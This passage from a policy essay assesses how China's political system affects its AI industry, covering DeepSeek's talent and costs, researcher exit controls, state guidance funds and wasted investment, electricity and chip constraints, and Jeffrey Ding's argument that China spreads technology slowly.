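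Investors were reacting partly to DeepSeek's statement that training V3 had cost less than $6 million. Zegart and Johnston (2025) point out in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that this figure covered only the final training run, and that experts put the true computing cost closer to half a billion dollars. R1 showed that a Chinese company with restricted hardware could follow the leaders within months, but not that it could do so for $6 million.

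DeepSeek also drew attention because it had hired mostly within China. Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of the people credited on its first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. The same researchers' June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 people, and the share with only Chinese affiliations is almost unchanged at 53.5%. But only 10 of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers are in that group, so foreign experience seems to have been more common in the core team than among the rest.

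These figures are imprecise because the people credited include data labellers and compliance staff as well as scientists, and because the career histories come from OpenAlex, a publications database that can confuse people with the same name. Zegart and Johnston list Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among current employers, though DeepSeek's engineers are unlikely to work at either. They also place Liang, who built his career in Hangzhou, among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States. Such errors would make the staff look more international than they are, so the true share of home-trained staff may be higher.

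Officials seem to have paid DeepSeek little attention before R1. On the day of the release, Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang, and the following month he sat in the front row at Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs. The attention also brought demands. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical failures delayed the release and led the company to return to Nvidia's chips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) cites a September 2026 report that the internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and another laboratory, Moonshot AI, had passed users' questions to the American model Claude.

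Officials have also taken more control over how DeepSeek's models reach other countries. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover models that run on servers abroad but not foreigners' use of a model through an online service. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that six days later, an account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and its competitor MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. Foreign developers had already been downloading DeepSeek's models for years, so the registration mainly established that later releases would also have to be registered.

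The Chinese state helped DeepSeek by paying for the universities that trained its staff, and Zegart and Johnston link 53 DeepSeek authors to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research body, or its institutes. Some observers credit the political system with DeepSeek's success, but South Korea and Taiwan also built excellent public engineering schools and kept them after becoming democracies.

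Others think DeepSeek succeeded because officials were not watching. A hedge fund could pay for research with no planned product, and no ministry set DeepSeek's targets. The trouble with Huawei's chips supports this account, since official interest appears to have slowed DeepSeek down. But Alibaba has had as much official attention as any company in China, and its Qwen models are among the most widely used open-weight models in the world.

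It is also possible that the political system had little to do with DeepSeek's success. The company had a rich founder who was interested in research, a large supply of good engineers, chips that High-Flyer had bought before American export controls blocked their sale, and methods that American laboratories had published. None of these depends on one-party rule, and together they explain most of what R1 achieved. The political system mattered more afterwards, when DeepSeek was too prominent for the government to ignore.

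Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind the American leaders since R1 but have not passed them. In January 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, calculated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Lee estimated a similar gap of six to twelve months for open-weight models in November 2026. Party rule has clearly not kept China out of the leading group, and the chip shortage could account for most of the remaining gap.

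### Where researchers train and work

If one-party rule drives away talented people, the effect should show in where Chinese researchers choose to live. The most widely cited figures come from MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute in Chicago, which studied researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) summarises the results. In 2019, 29% of the 675 researchers sampled had taken their first degree in China, more than in any other country, but only 11% of the sample worked there, while 59% worked in the United States. By 2022 nearly half had done so, and Chinese institutions employed 28% of the total and American ones 42%.

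China was losing many of its best researchers in 2019, but by 2022 it was keeping more of them. Democracies can also lose researchers on this scale. Graduates from India made up 11% of the authors at American institutions in 2019, the same share as graduates from Europe. Researchers go where the best laboratories and salaries are, and they had less reason to leave China as its companies began to train models close to the frontier.

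Most of the Chinese researchers who had already moved to America stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, tracked the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and were at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. The 10 included Yang Zhilin, who finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

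The Hoover Institution update found that 70.3% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors had ended up in China, but this isn't directly comparable with Sheehan and Zhuang's result because the two studies started from different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang began with people in America and looked at who left, while Zegart and Johnston began with people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, most of whom would naturally be in China. Zegart and Johnston's figures show how much DeepSeek gained from people with foreign experience, but not what share of Chinese researchers in America go home.

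American policy has also pushed people toward China. From 2018 the US government restricted and delayed visas for some Chinese students, and prosecutors charged Chinese-born scientists in cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. MIT Technology Review (2024) reported that border officers had questioned or turned away quite a few Chinese graduate students. Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, which favours a less confrontational foreign policy, argues that such restrictions weaken America's supply of talent more than they hurt China. Chinese researchers may therefore stay home to avoid the American visa system, so staying is weak evidence of what they think of Party rule.

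### Exit controls and Manus

China has long required officials, executives of state companies and some scientists to get permission before travelling abroad. On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that government agencies had begun to require the same of people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* described companies asking senior researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that started at DeepSeek.

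Chinese officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after the sale of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for users). Its founders built the company in China and moved it to Singapore in 2025. At the end of that year, Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. Chinese officials opened a review, and in March 2026 they reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China, according to CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a paper from a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls. Beijing eventually ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

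The Jerusalem Post reported that the authorities accused the companies of breaking outbound investment laws without naming the laws. New rules require companies in sensitive industries to get approval before transferring staff across borders. Moving a company's headquarters to Singapore had been a common way for Chinese founders to attract foreign investors or buyers. The Manus case showed that Beijing may still treat such a company as Chinese. That lowers the value of starting an AI company in China, because founders can no longer count on selling it to a foreign buyer.

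A separate set of exit rules took effect on 15 September 2026. Under Article 4, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other central departments may stop citizens from leaving China if those citizens have broken export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article's other bans last between six months and three years, but this one has no stated limit. The authorities must give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

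Lawyers disagree about how broadly Article 4 applies. Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, say that it creates no general system of exit approval and that officials may not stop people from leaving merely because of their job or employer. CISTEC reads it as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of specific rules. The wording supports Song and Guan's reading because it requires a violation. For the same reason, Article 4 cannot be the basis for the approvals Bloomberg reported, which apply to people who have not been accused of anything. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company, had found no reported use of the new power as of 6 November 2026.

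On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children now also needed approval, even for short trips. The measure is not a blanket ban, according to a summary of the report (黃, 2026, *怕都跑去美國？*), and it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone under restriction. An executive whose family must stay behind is much less likely to settle abroad, whether or not officials intended that effect.

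Beijing imposed the exit controls to keep key technology, expertise and sensitive information from reaching the United States, according to Bloomberg's sources. Some democracies have the same worry. Taiwan, for example, requires people who work on certain state-funded technologies to get approval before they visit China. But Taiwan's rule covers travel to only one hostile neighbour, and people can challenge a refusal in court. A Chinese researcher may need permission to travel anywhere abroad, and has little chance of getting a judge to overrule a refusal. Of the policies in this section, exit controls are the clearest effect of authoritarian rule.

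Restrictions on leaving China may keep today's leading engineers in the country but could also discourage the next generation from staying. According to InternetUA's summary, Bloomberg warns that people with global ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. The restrictions apply once someone becomes important, so a student who wants to keep the option of working abroad has a reason to leave before then. Researchers already abroad face a similar choice, because taking a senior job in China could mean giving up the freedom to leave again.

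China has a good deal to lose if Chinese researchers abroad stay away. The 80 DeepSeek authors with American experience are the most cited group in the company, averaging 4,108 citations each, and Moonshot AI exists because one graduate of an American university returned to China. The 2025 Carnegie count was finished before the new controls began, so it cannot show whether they are keeping researchers away. The first evidence would probably come from where Chinese students who finish doctorates abroad in 2026 and 2027 choose to work, though American visa rules will also affect their decisions.

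## Can the Chinese state build and spread AI faster than its rivals?

Chinese officials control much of the country's money and land, as well as building permits, and can use all three to support a technology they favour. Whether this speeds up AI depends on how well they spend the money and whether the technology reaches ordinary factories and offices.

### State money

Much of the money comes through government guidance funds, which are state-backed and buy stakes in companies in favoured industries. A government agency usually runs the fund and can veto its investments. The agency puts in money from taxes and land sales, and state-owned companies and state banks add more. Some funds buy shares in companies directly, but 73% of the money passes through other funds first. To find out where it ended up, *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) follows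 ownership records through four layers of funds.

One paper counted 1,863 Chinese government funds and $912 billion in the decade to mid-2023. In a typical year, that is about as much as the United States spent on all its industrial policies. Some 23% of the money, or roughly $210 billion, went to AI firms, but that figure is probably too high for two reasons. First, the paper describes the $912 billion in one place as money invested and in another as the funds' total capital, which they may not have spent in full. Second, it draws its AI firms from a pool of 1.4 million companies in the official business register, far more than could be seriously developing AI. Private venture funds put 21% of their money into AI, so the state favoured AI only slightly more than private investors did.

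Private funds invest mostly in the rich coastal cities, while government funds invest across the country, partly because many must invest locally. Local governments created an average of 238 funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and about 115 a year after that. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) links the boom to a reform of China's Budget Law. KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* reports that about one in three Chinese startups took direct investment from state institutions between 2019 and 2023.

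Local governments also pay AI firms directly. After the national AI plan of 2017, one development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI fund and offered each firm that moved there 5 million yuan for research, according to Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*

Government funds tend to pick companies that look weaker. Before the investment, their AI firms had released less software than the firms private funds chose. Afterwards they grew faster, and by 2023 their software output had risen by 500%. But they still produced less in total than privately funded firms, and a high percentage increase is easier to reach from a small base. A firm that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from 10 to 40 grows by only 300% but releases three times as many new products.

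The faster growth may mean that local officials spot promising firms that investors in Shanghai overlook. Firms with investors from their own region later released more software than firms with outside investors, even though the two groups started out level. But this was also true of private funds, so the advantage seems to come from the investor being nearby rather than from being part of the state. Officials can also help companies they partly own by giving them contracts or permits, and it is impossible to tell from the data how much of the growth came from this help and how much from good selection.

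Private investors seem to take state investment as a good sign. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* notes that of the 4,115 AI firms that received both state and private money, 71% got the state's first. The effect was strongest where a government fund had itself chosen the company and the company had little software to show. Beraja and colleagues suggest that state investment shows private funds which firms fit official policy. This is useful in China because a change of policy can ruin a business, but investors would need the signal less if policy were more predictable.

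### Waste

China's chip industry has produced the most expensive failures. In 2017 a company called HSMC announced a 128 billion yuan (about $19 billion) chip factory in Wuhan, and it later hired a former senior executive of TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker. It ran out of money, the district government took it over in 2020, and it closed without selling a chip. Victor Shih, who directs the 21st Century China Center at the University of California, San Diego, described the wider problem to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. When a chip company applies for a loan, the state bank asks an expert panel at the industry ministry whether the technology is real. Shih said that companies submitted bogus projects and shared the money with the officials who approved them, and that dozens of those officials went to jail.

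Data centres have been another source of waste. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. Many local governments and investors had rushed to build after ChatGPT appeared, often in remote areas with cheap power. These areas suit training models, which can happen anywhere, but not running services that must respond to users quickly. Some of China's chips therefore stood idle even though the country was short of advanced ones.

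*Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* attributes such failures to conflicting interests. Beijing wants strategic technology, private fund managers want profits, and local leaders want promotion. Shih adds that large projects produce kickbacks, which officials can share with superiors to win promotion. If he is right, officials have a reason to keep building even when Beijing tells them to stop.

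The best estimate of the total cost of China's industrial policy comes from the International Monetary Fund. *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025) puts the cost of cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured industries at about 4% of GDP a year. It also estimates that industrial policy shifts capital and workers to less productive uses, so that China gets about 1.2% less output from the same resources. This is a reduction in the level of output, not in the annual growth rate. These estimates cover all favoured industries, of which AI is a small part. They also measure current losses, so they would miss the benefit if today's subsidies created a strong industry in ten years' time.

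Arthur Kroeber, a founder of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, thinks such benefits can justify the waste. In *Why China's manufacturing economy is dominating*, a conversation with Patel, he compared the Chinese state to a giant venture capital fund that accepts losses for a very long time because a few successes can pay for everything else. He pointed to electric cars, on which China spent an estimated $200 billion to $300 billion with little return for years before it became a leading producer. By contrast, after the United States lost money on a loan to one solar company, Solyndra, many Americans concluded that industrial policy doesn't work.

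Shih's reply to the same argument was that people notice the successes and forget the failures. He estimated that there were perhaps more than a dozen failures for every state-funded success, and said that the carmaker BYD and the phone maker Xiaomi were mainly privately funded at the start. A high failure rate is normal in venture capital, so the more important objection is whether the state deserves credit for the successes. Kroeber's own account of electric cars partly supports Shih. The government tried and failed for about 25 years to build national champions through joint ventures with foreign carmakers. Subsidies then helped BYD master batteries, but Kroeber says its cars became attractive only after Tesla opened a Shanghai factory in 2019 and showed local firms what buyers wanted.

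Kroeber thinks the spending works because companies have to compete. A company with good connections can win protection at home, but it can't rig the world market, so exporters have to improve. That pressure is weaker for AI chips, because export controls limit the foreign competition that Huawei and its Chinese rivals face at home. Chinese language model laboratories face more of it, since they compete hard with one another and with American ones. The Asset's *China US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* argues that the state has also learned from the chip scandals and now runs innovation more like a digital platform, drawing firms in with subsidies and other incentives.

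### The engineering state

Dan Wang, a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, calls China an "engineering state" and America a "lawyerly society". In *Breakneck* (2025), he argues that China's leaders try to solve most problems by building, while America's elite, many of whom trained as lawyers, are better at stopping things. In his Hoover Institution interview, he named manufacturing, electrification and construction as China's growing advantages, and litigation and political gridlock as the West's handicap. But he doesn't recommend the Chinese model as it stands. Conversations with Tyler's *Dan Wang on What China and America Can Learn from Each Other* summarises his advice as making America 20% more engineering-minded and China 50% more lawyerly, so that the Party would stop stifling people's rights and creativity.

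For AI, the contrast matters most in electricity. China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, against about 4,400 in the United States. Kroeber told Patel that China has more than twice America's generating capacity, that its renewable plants alone match total American capacity, and that it adds roughly the capacity of France or Britain every year. But the International Energy Agency estimated that the United States accounted for about 45% of the electricity data centres used worldwide in 2024, and China for about 25%.

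AI had little to do with China's decision to build so many power stations. According to Kroeber, factories were running short of electricity in the early 2000s, and planners later wanted power for electric cars and high-speed trains. They turned to wind and solar because coal was dirty and China would have had to import most other fuels. The resulting power supply now suits AI very well, but it is evidence of the value of plentiful infrastructure more than of foresight about AI.

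One-party rule does help China build faster. Shih explained that a city's Party secretary is the boss of most local regulators and can overrule them, whereas in America each regulation has supporters who gain from a long process. Residents who object to a power line in China have little chance of stopping it in court. But democracies have also built fast when they wanted to. France switched most of its electricity to nuclear power in about fifteen years, and Japan built the first high-speed railway. Kroeber thinks any successful Chinese government would pursue technology and self-sufficiency much as this one does. The political system probably explains some of China's speed, but a good part comes from its stage of development and its huge manufacturing base.

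### Power and chips

Cheap electricity saves little, because chips account for most of the cost of AI computing. Suppose an advanced chip costs $30,000, lasts four years and draws one kilowatt, including its cooling. The chip then costs $7,500 a year. Running it all year takes 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $700 at 8 cents each and $350 at 4 cents. Halving the price of power therefore saves a little over 4% of the total. If a Chinese company needs four weaker chips to do the same work, each drawing as much power, its electricity costs $1,400 a year even at 4 cents, twice what its American rival pays at 8 cents.

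An American company with enough chips may have to wait years for a grid connection, but a Chinese company usually won't, because China has plentiful power. That power also helps China make up for weaker chips by using more of them. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Huawei showed a system that links 8,192 of its chips, which is practical only where electricity is abundant. But Huawei must still manufacture all those chips, and engineers must keep thousands of them exchanging data without long delays or failures.

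Despite this approach, China's leading laboratories still rely on foreign hardware. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) cites people in the industry who said Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best international ones. The most advanced Chinese models still depended largely on chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, which companies accessed through partners abroad. Adapting software to domestic chips also took up engineers' time. For now, some of China's most important training happens abroad, where it can't use China's cheap electricity.

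Patel suggested that an authoritarian government could at least pool its scarce chips by ordering Huawei and ByteDance to give theirs to the best lab. Kroeber was confident that China would not do this, because large companies have their own revenue and allies in central and local government, and because China almost never settles on a single national monopoly. Patel said that this lowered his estimate of China's chances. Despite its whole-nation system, China has therefore not pooled its chips, the step that would help most with the shortage.

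### Debt and the Party's nerves

Shih and Kroeber disagree about how much government debt has funded this building. Shih estimates that local governments owe 120% to 140% of GDP, bringing total government debt close to 200%. Kroeber thinks the total is probably under 100%, because larger estimates count the same loan at several levels of government. He also points out that all debt in China, public and private, comes to about 300% of GDP, so Shih's figure would leave surprisingly little for companies and households. Neither can be sure, because it is often unclear whether a local government backs a company's loan.

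Neither Shih nor Kroeber expects debt to stop Beijing from funding AI, so their disagreement matters less here than it seems. Shih says that some teachers and civil servants go unpaid for four or five months a year while money still goes to defence and technology, because the financial system serves Xi Jinping's priorities. A government that had to win elections would find this much harder. Kroeber accepts that the focus on technology now holds back living standards, and adds that the state has tightened control of finance, health care and internet services, where many of the jobs would otherwise be.

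Shih and Kroeber differ more on whether the Party will let AI develop at full speed. Shih cites a Davos speech in which Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science policy, said China should not go all out on AI before it has the brakes. Shih expects the Party to place people in companies and agencies who can shut a system down. Kroeber expects the leadership to treat AI as it treated the internet, which it also considered dangerous but promoted anyway and learned to control. Both spoke in 2025, and Beijing's decisions since then on using AI at home fit Kroeber's forecast better. But Shih's worry applies mostly to systems much more capable than those of 2025, so it may be too early to judge.

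Shih also sees a danger in how Xi makes decisions. Xi has moved many decisions into small groups where almost everyone else ranks below him and nobody dares to disagree. This can help a good policy start quickly, but it makes bad policies hard to stop, as the last year of "zero covid" showed.

### Ding's diffusion deficit

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks most comparisons of China and America wrongly focus on innovation capacity, the ability to produce new technology first, rather than diffusion capacity, the ability to spread it through the whole economy. A general-purpose technology such as electricity raises productivity only when many ordinary businesses use it, which takes decades. Ding argues that a country with a diffusion deficit, meaning it invents much better than it adopts, will look stronger than it is.

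The Soviet Union is Ding's main precedent. It launched the first satellite, and by 1970 it led the world in research spending as a share of national output. In one comparison of technological progress in nine fields, it ranked first at pioneering innovations and last at spreading them. In 1969 the Central Intelligence Agency found no major Soviet industry whose average technology matched the West's. Soviet growth then slowed sharply, which surprised people who had judged the country's progress by its numbers of scientists and patents.

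Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, finds a similar gap in China between developing new technology and spreading it. In the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking of countries, China's average rank was 13.8 on innovation indicators and about 34 places lower on diffusion indicators. The United States also ranked lower on diffusion, but only by 15 places (26.9, compared with 11.9 on innovation). In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Ding adds that China ranked 83rd for access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States, and that its businesses had been slow to adopt industrial software and robots.

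Ding counted 29 universities in China and 159 in the United States that could train ordinary AI engineers in 2020 and 2021. A university qualified if it employed at least one researcher who had published a paper at a leading AI conference. This is a reasonable but rough measure of how widely expertise has spread. It doesn't measure how many engineers each university trains, and Chinese universities have published much more at these conferences since 2021.

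Income may explain a good part of China's diffusion deficit. People and companies in poorer countries own fewer computers and buy less software, so a middle-income country will normally rank well below a rich one. China is unusual in ranking so high on innovation for its income. The Soviet comparison also has limits, because Soviet factories answered to planners and faced almost no competition, while most Chinese companies will lose business if a rival uses a new technology better.

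Ding suggests political causes for the deficit but has not shown that one-party rule is to blame. In his paper, he says that favouritism toward state firms may slow diffusion, and he calls for more research. In the ChinaFile interview *US May Be Overstating China's Technological Prowess*, he blamed much of the problem on "vestiges of central planning" in Chinese science and technology. The political scientist Daniel Drezner titled his essay in a roundtable on Ding's book "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions" (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*). Ding's evidence can therefore support the claim that China spreads technology slowly, but it doesn't show that democracy would speed this up.

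### Adoption since AI Plus

The Chinese government seems to share Ding's view of what matters. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, testified to Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. AI Plus, the national plan of August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. It calls for the "penetration rate" of AI devices, agents and applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

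The plan doesn't say what these are percentages of. If a phone with an AI photo editor counts as an AI device, China may already be close to the first target. If the target means that 70% of factories run AI agents, China is very far from it. Sheehan thinks the vagueness matters little, because such plans work as signals. Officials learn that they can win promotion by doing something for AI, and companies rush to get the subsidies.

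Sheehan doubted that the signal would work as well as it did in 2015 or 2017. Local government revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from a peak of about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, partly because the tech crackdown had destroyed investors' trust. Building a language model into a company's work is also much harder than putting a restaurant on a delivery app. But Sheehan noted that the richest cities, where most AI companies are, still have money, and that the plan gives cautious officials permission to experiment.

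Chinese consumers have taken up AI quickly. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 249 million users of generative AI in December 2024, 515 million in June 2025 and 602 million that December, or 42.8% of the population. Most of the increase came before the government published AI Plus, so free apps and the excitement over DeepSeek probably did more than the plan. The count includes people who rarely use AI, and it doesn't measure whether AI made them more productive. The Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, which leaves out people who used only other products. The Chinese and American surveys measure things too different to rank the countries, but they don't suggest that Chinese consumers are far behind. Ding had already treated consumer technology, such as mobile payments, as an exception to China's slow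 diffusion.

Business use is a better test of Ding's argument, and the evidence is mixed. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, according to the International Federation of Robotics. This is hard to reconcile with slow adoption of robots, although many of these machines repeat fixed movements and use no AI. In offices, state-owned companies and local governments hurried to announce that they were using DeepSeek in early 2025. A few months later, Ding's newsletter ChinAI carried an assessment describing this adoption as "shallow, narrow, and slow". Announcing adoption is easy and pleases superiors, so official counts of adopters are likely to overstate real use. The US Census Bureau instead asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks, and in August 2025 a little under 10% said yes. China publishes no closely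 comparable figure.

Ding still holds that diffusion will decide the contest, as he said in Good Authority's podcast *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). In a South China Morning Post interview reposted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), he called the contest a "diffusion marathon" that will last for decades. AI Plus has been running for little more than a year, which is too short a part of that period to confirm or refute his view of China.

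Fast adoption would also be politically risky for the Party. In Wuhan, taxi drivers protested against Baidu's driverless cars. Under AI Plus, officials are supposed to assess the risk to jobs and limit the damage. Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that rapid adoption could bring strong growth and social unrest at the same time. Elected governments worry about unemployment too, but the Party, unlike them, cannot lose office without the whole political system falling. It may therefore slow adoption in the industries where AI would replace the most workers.
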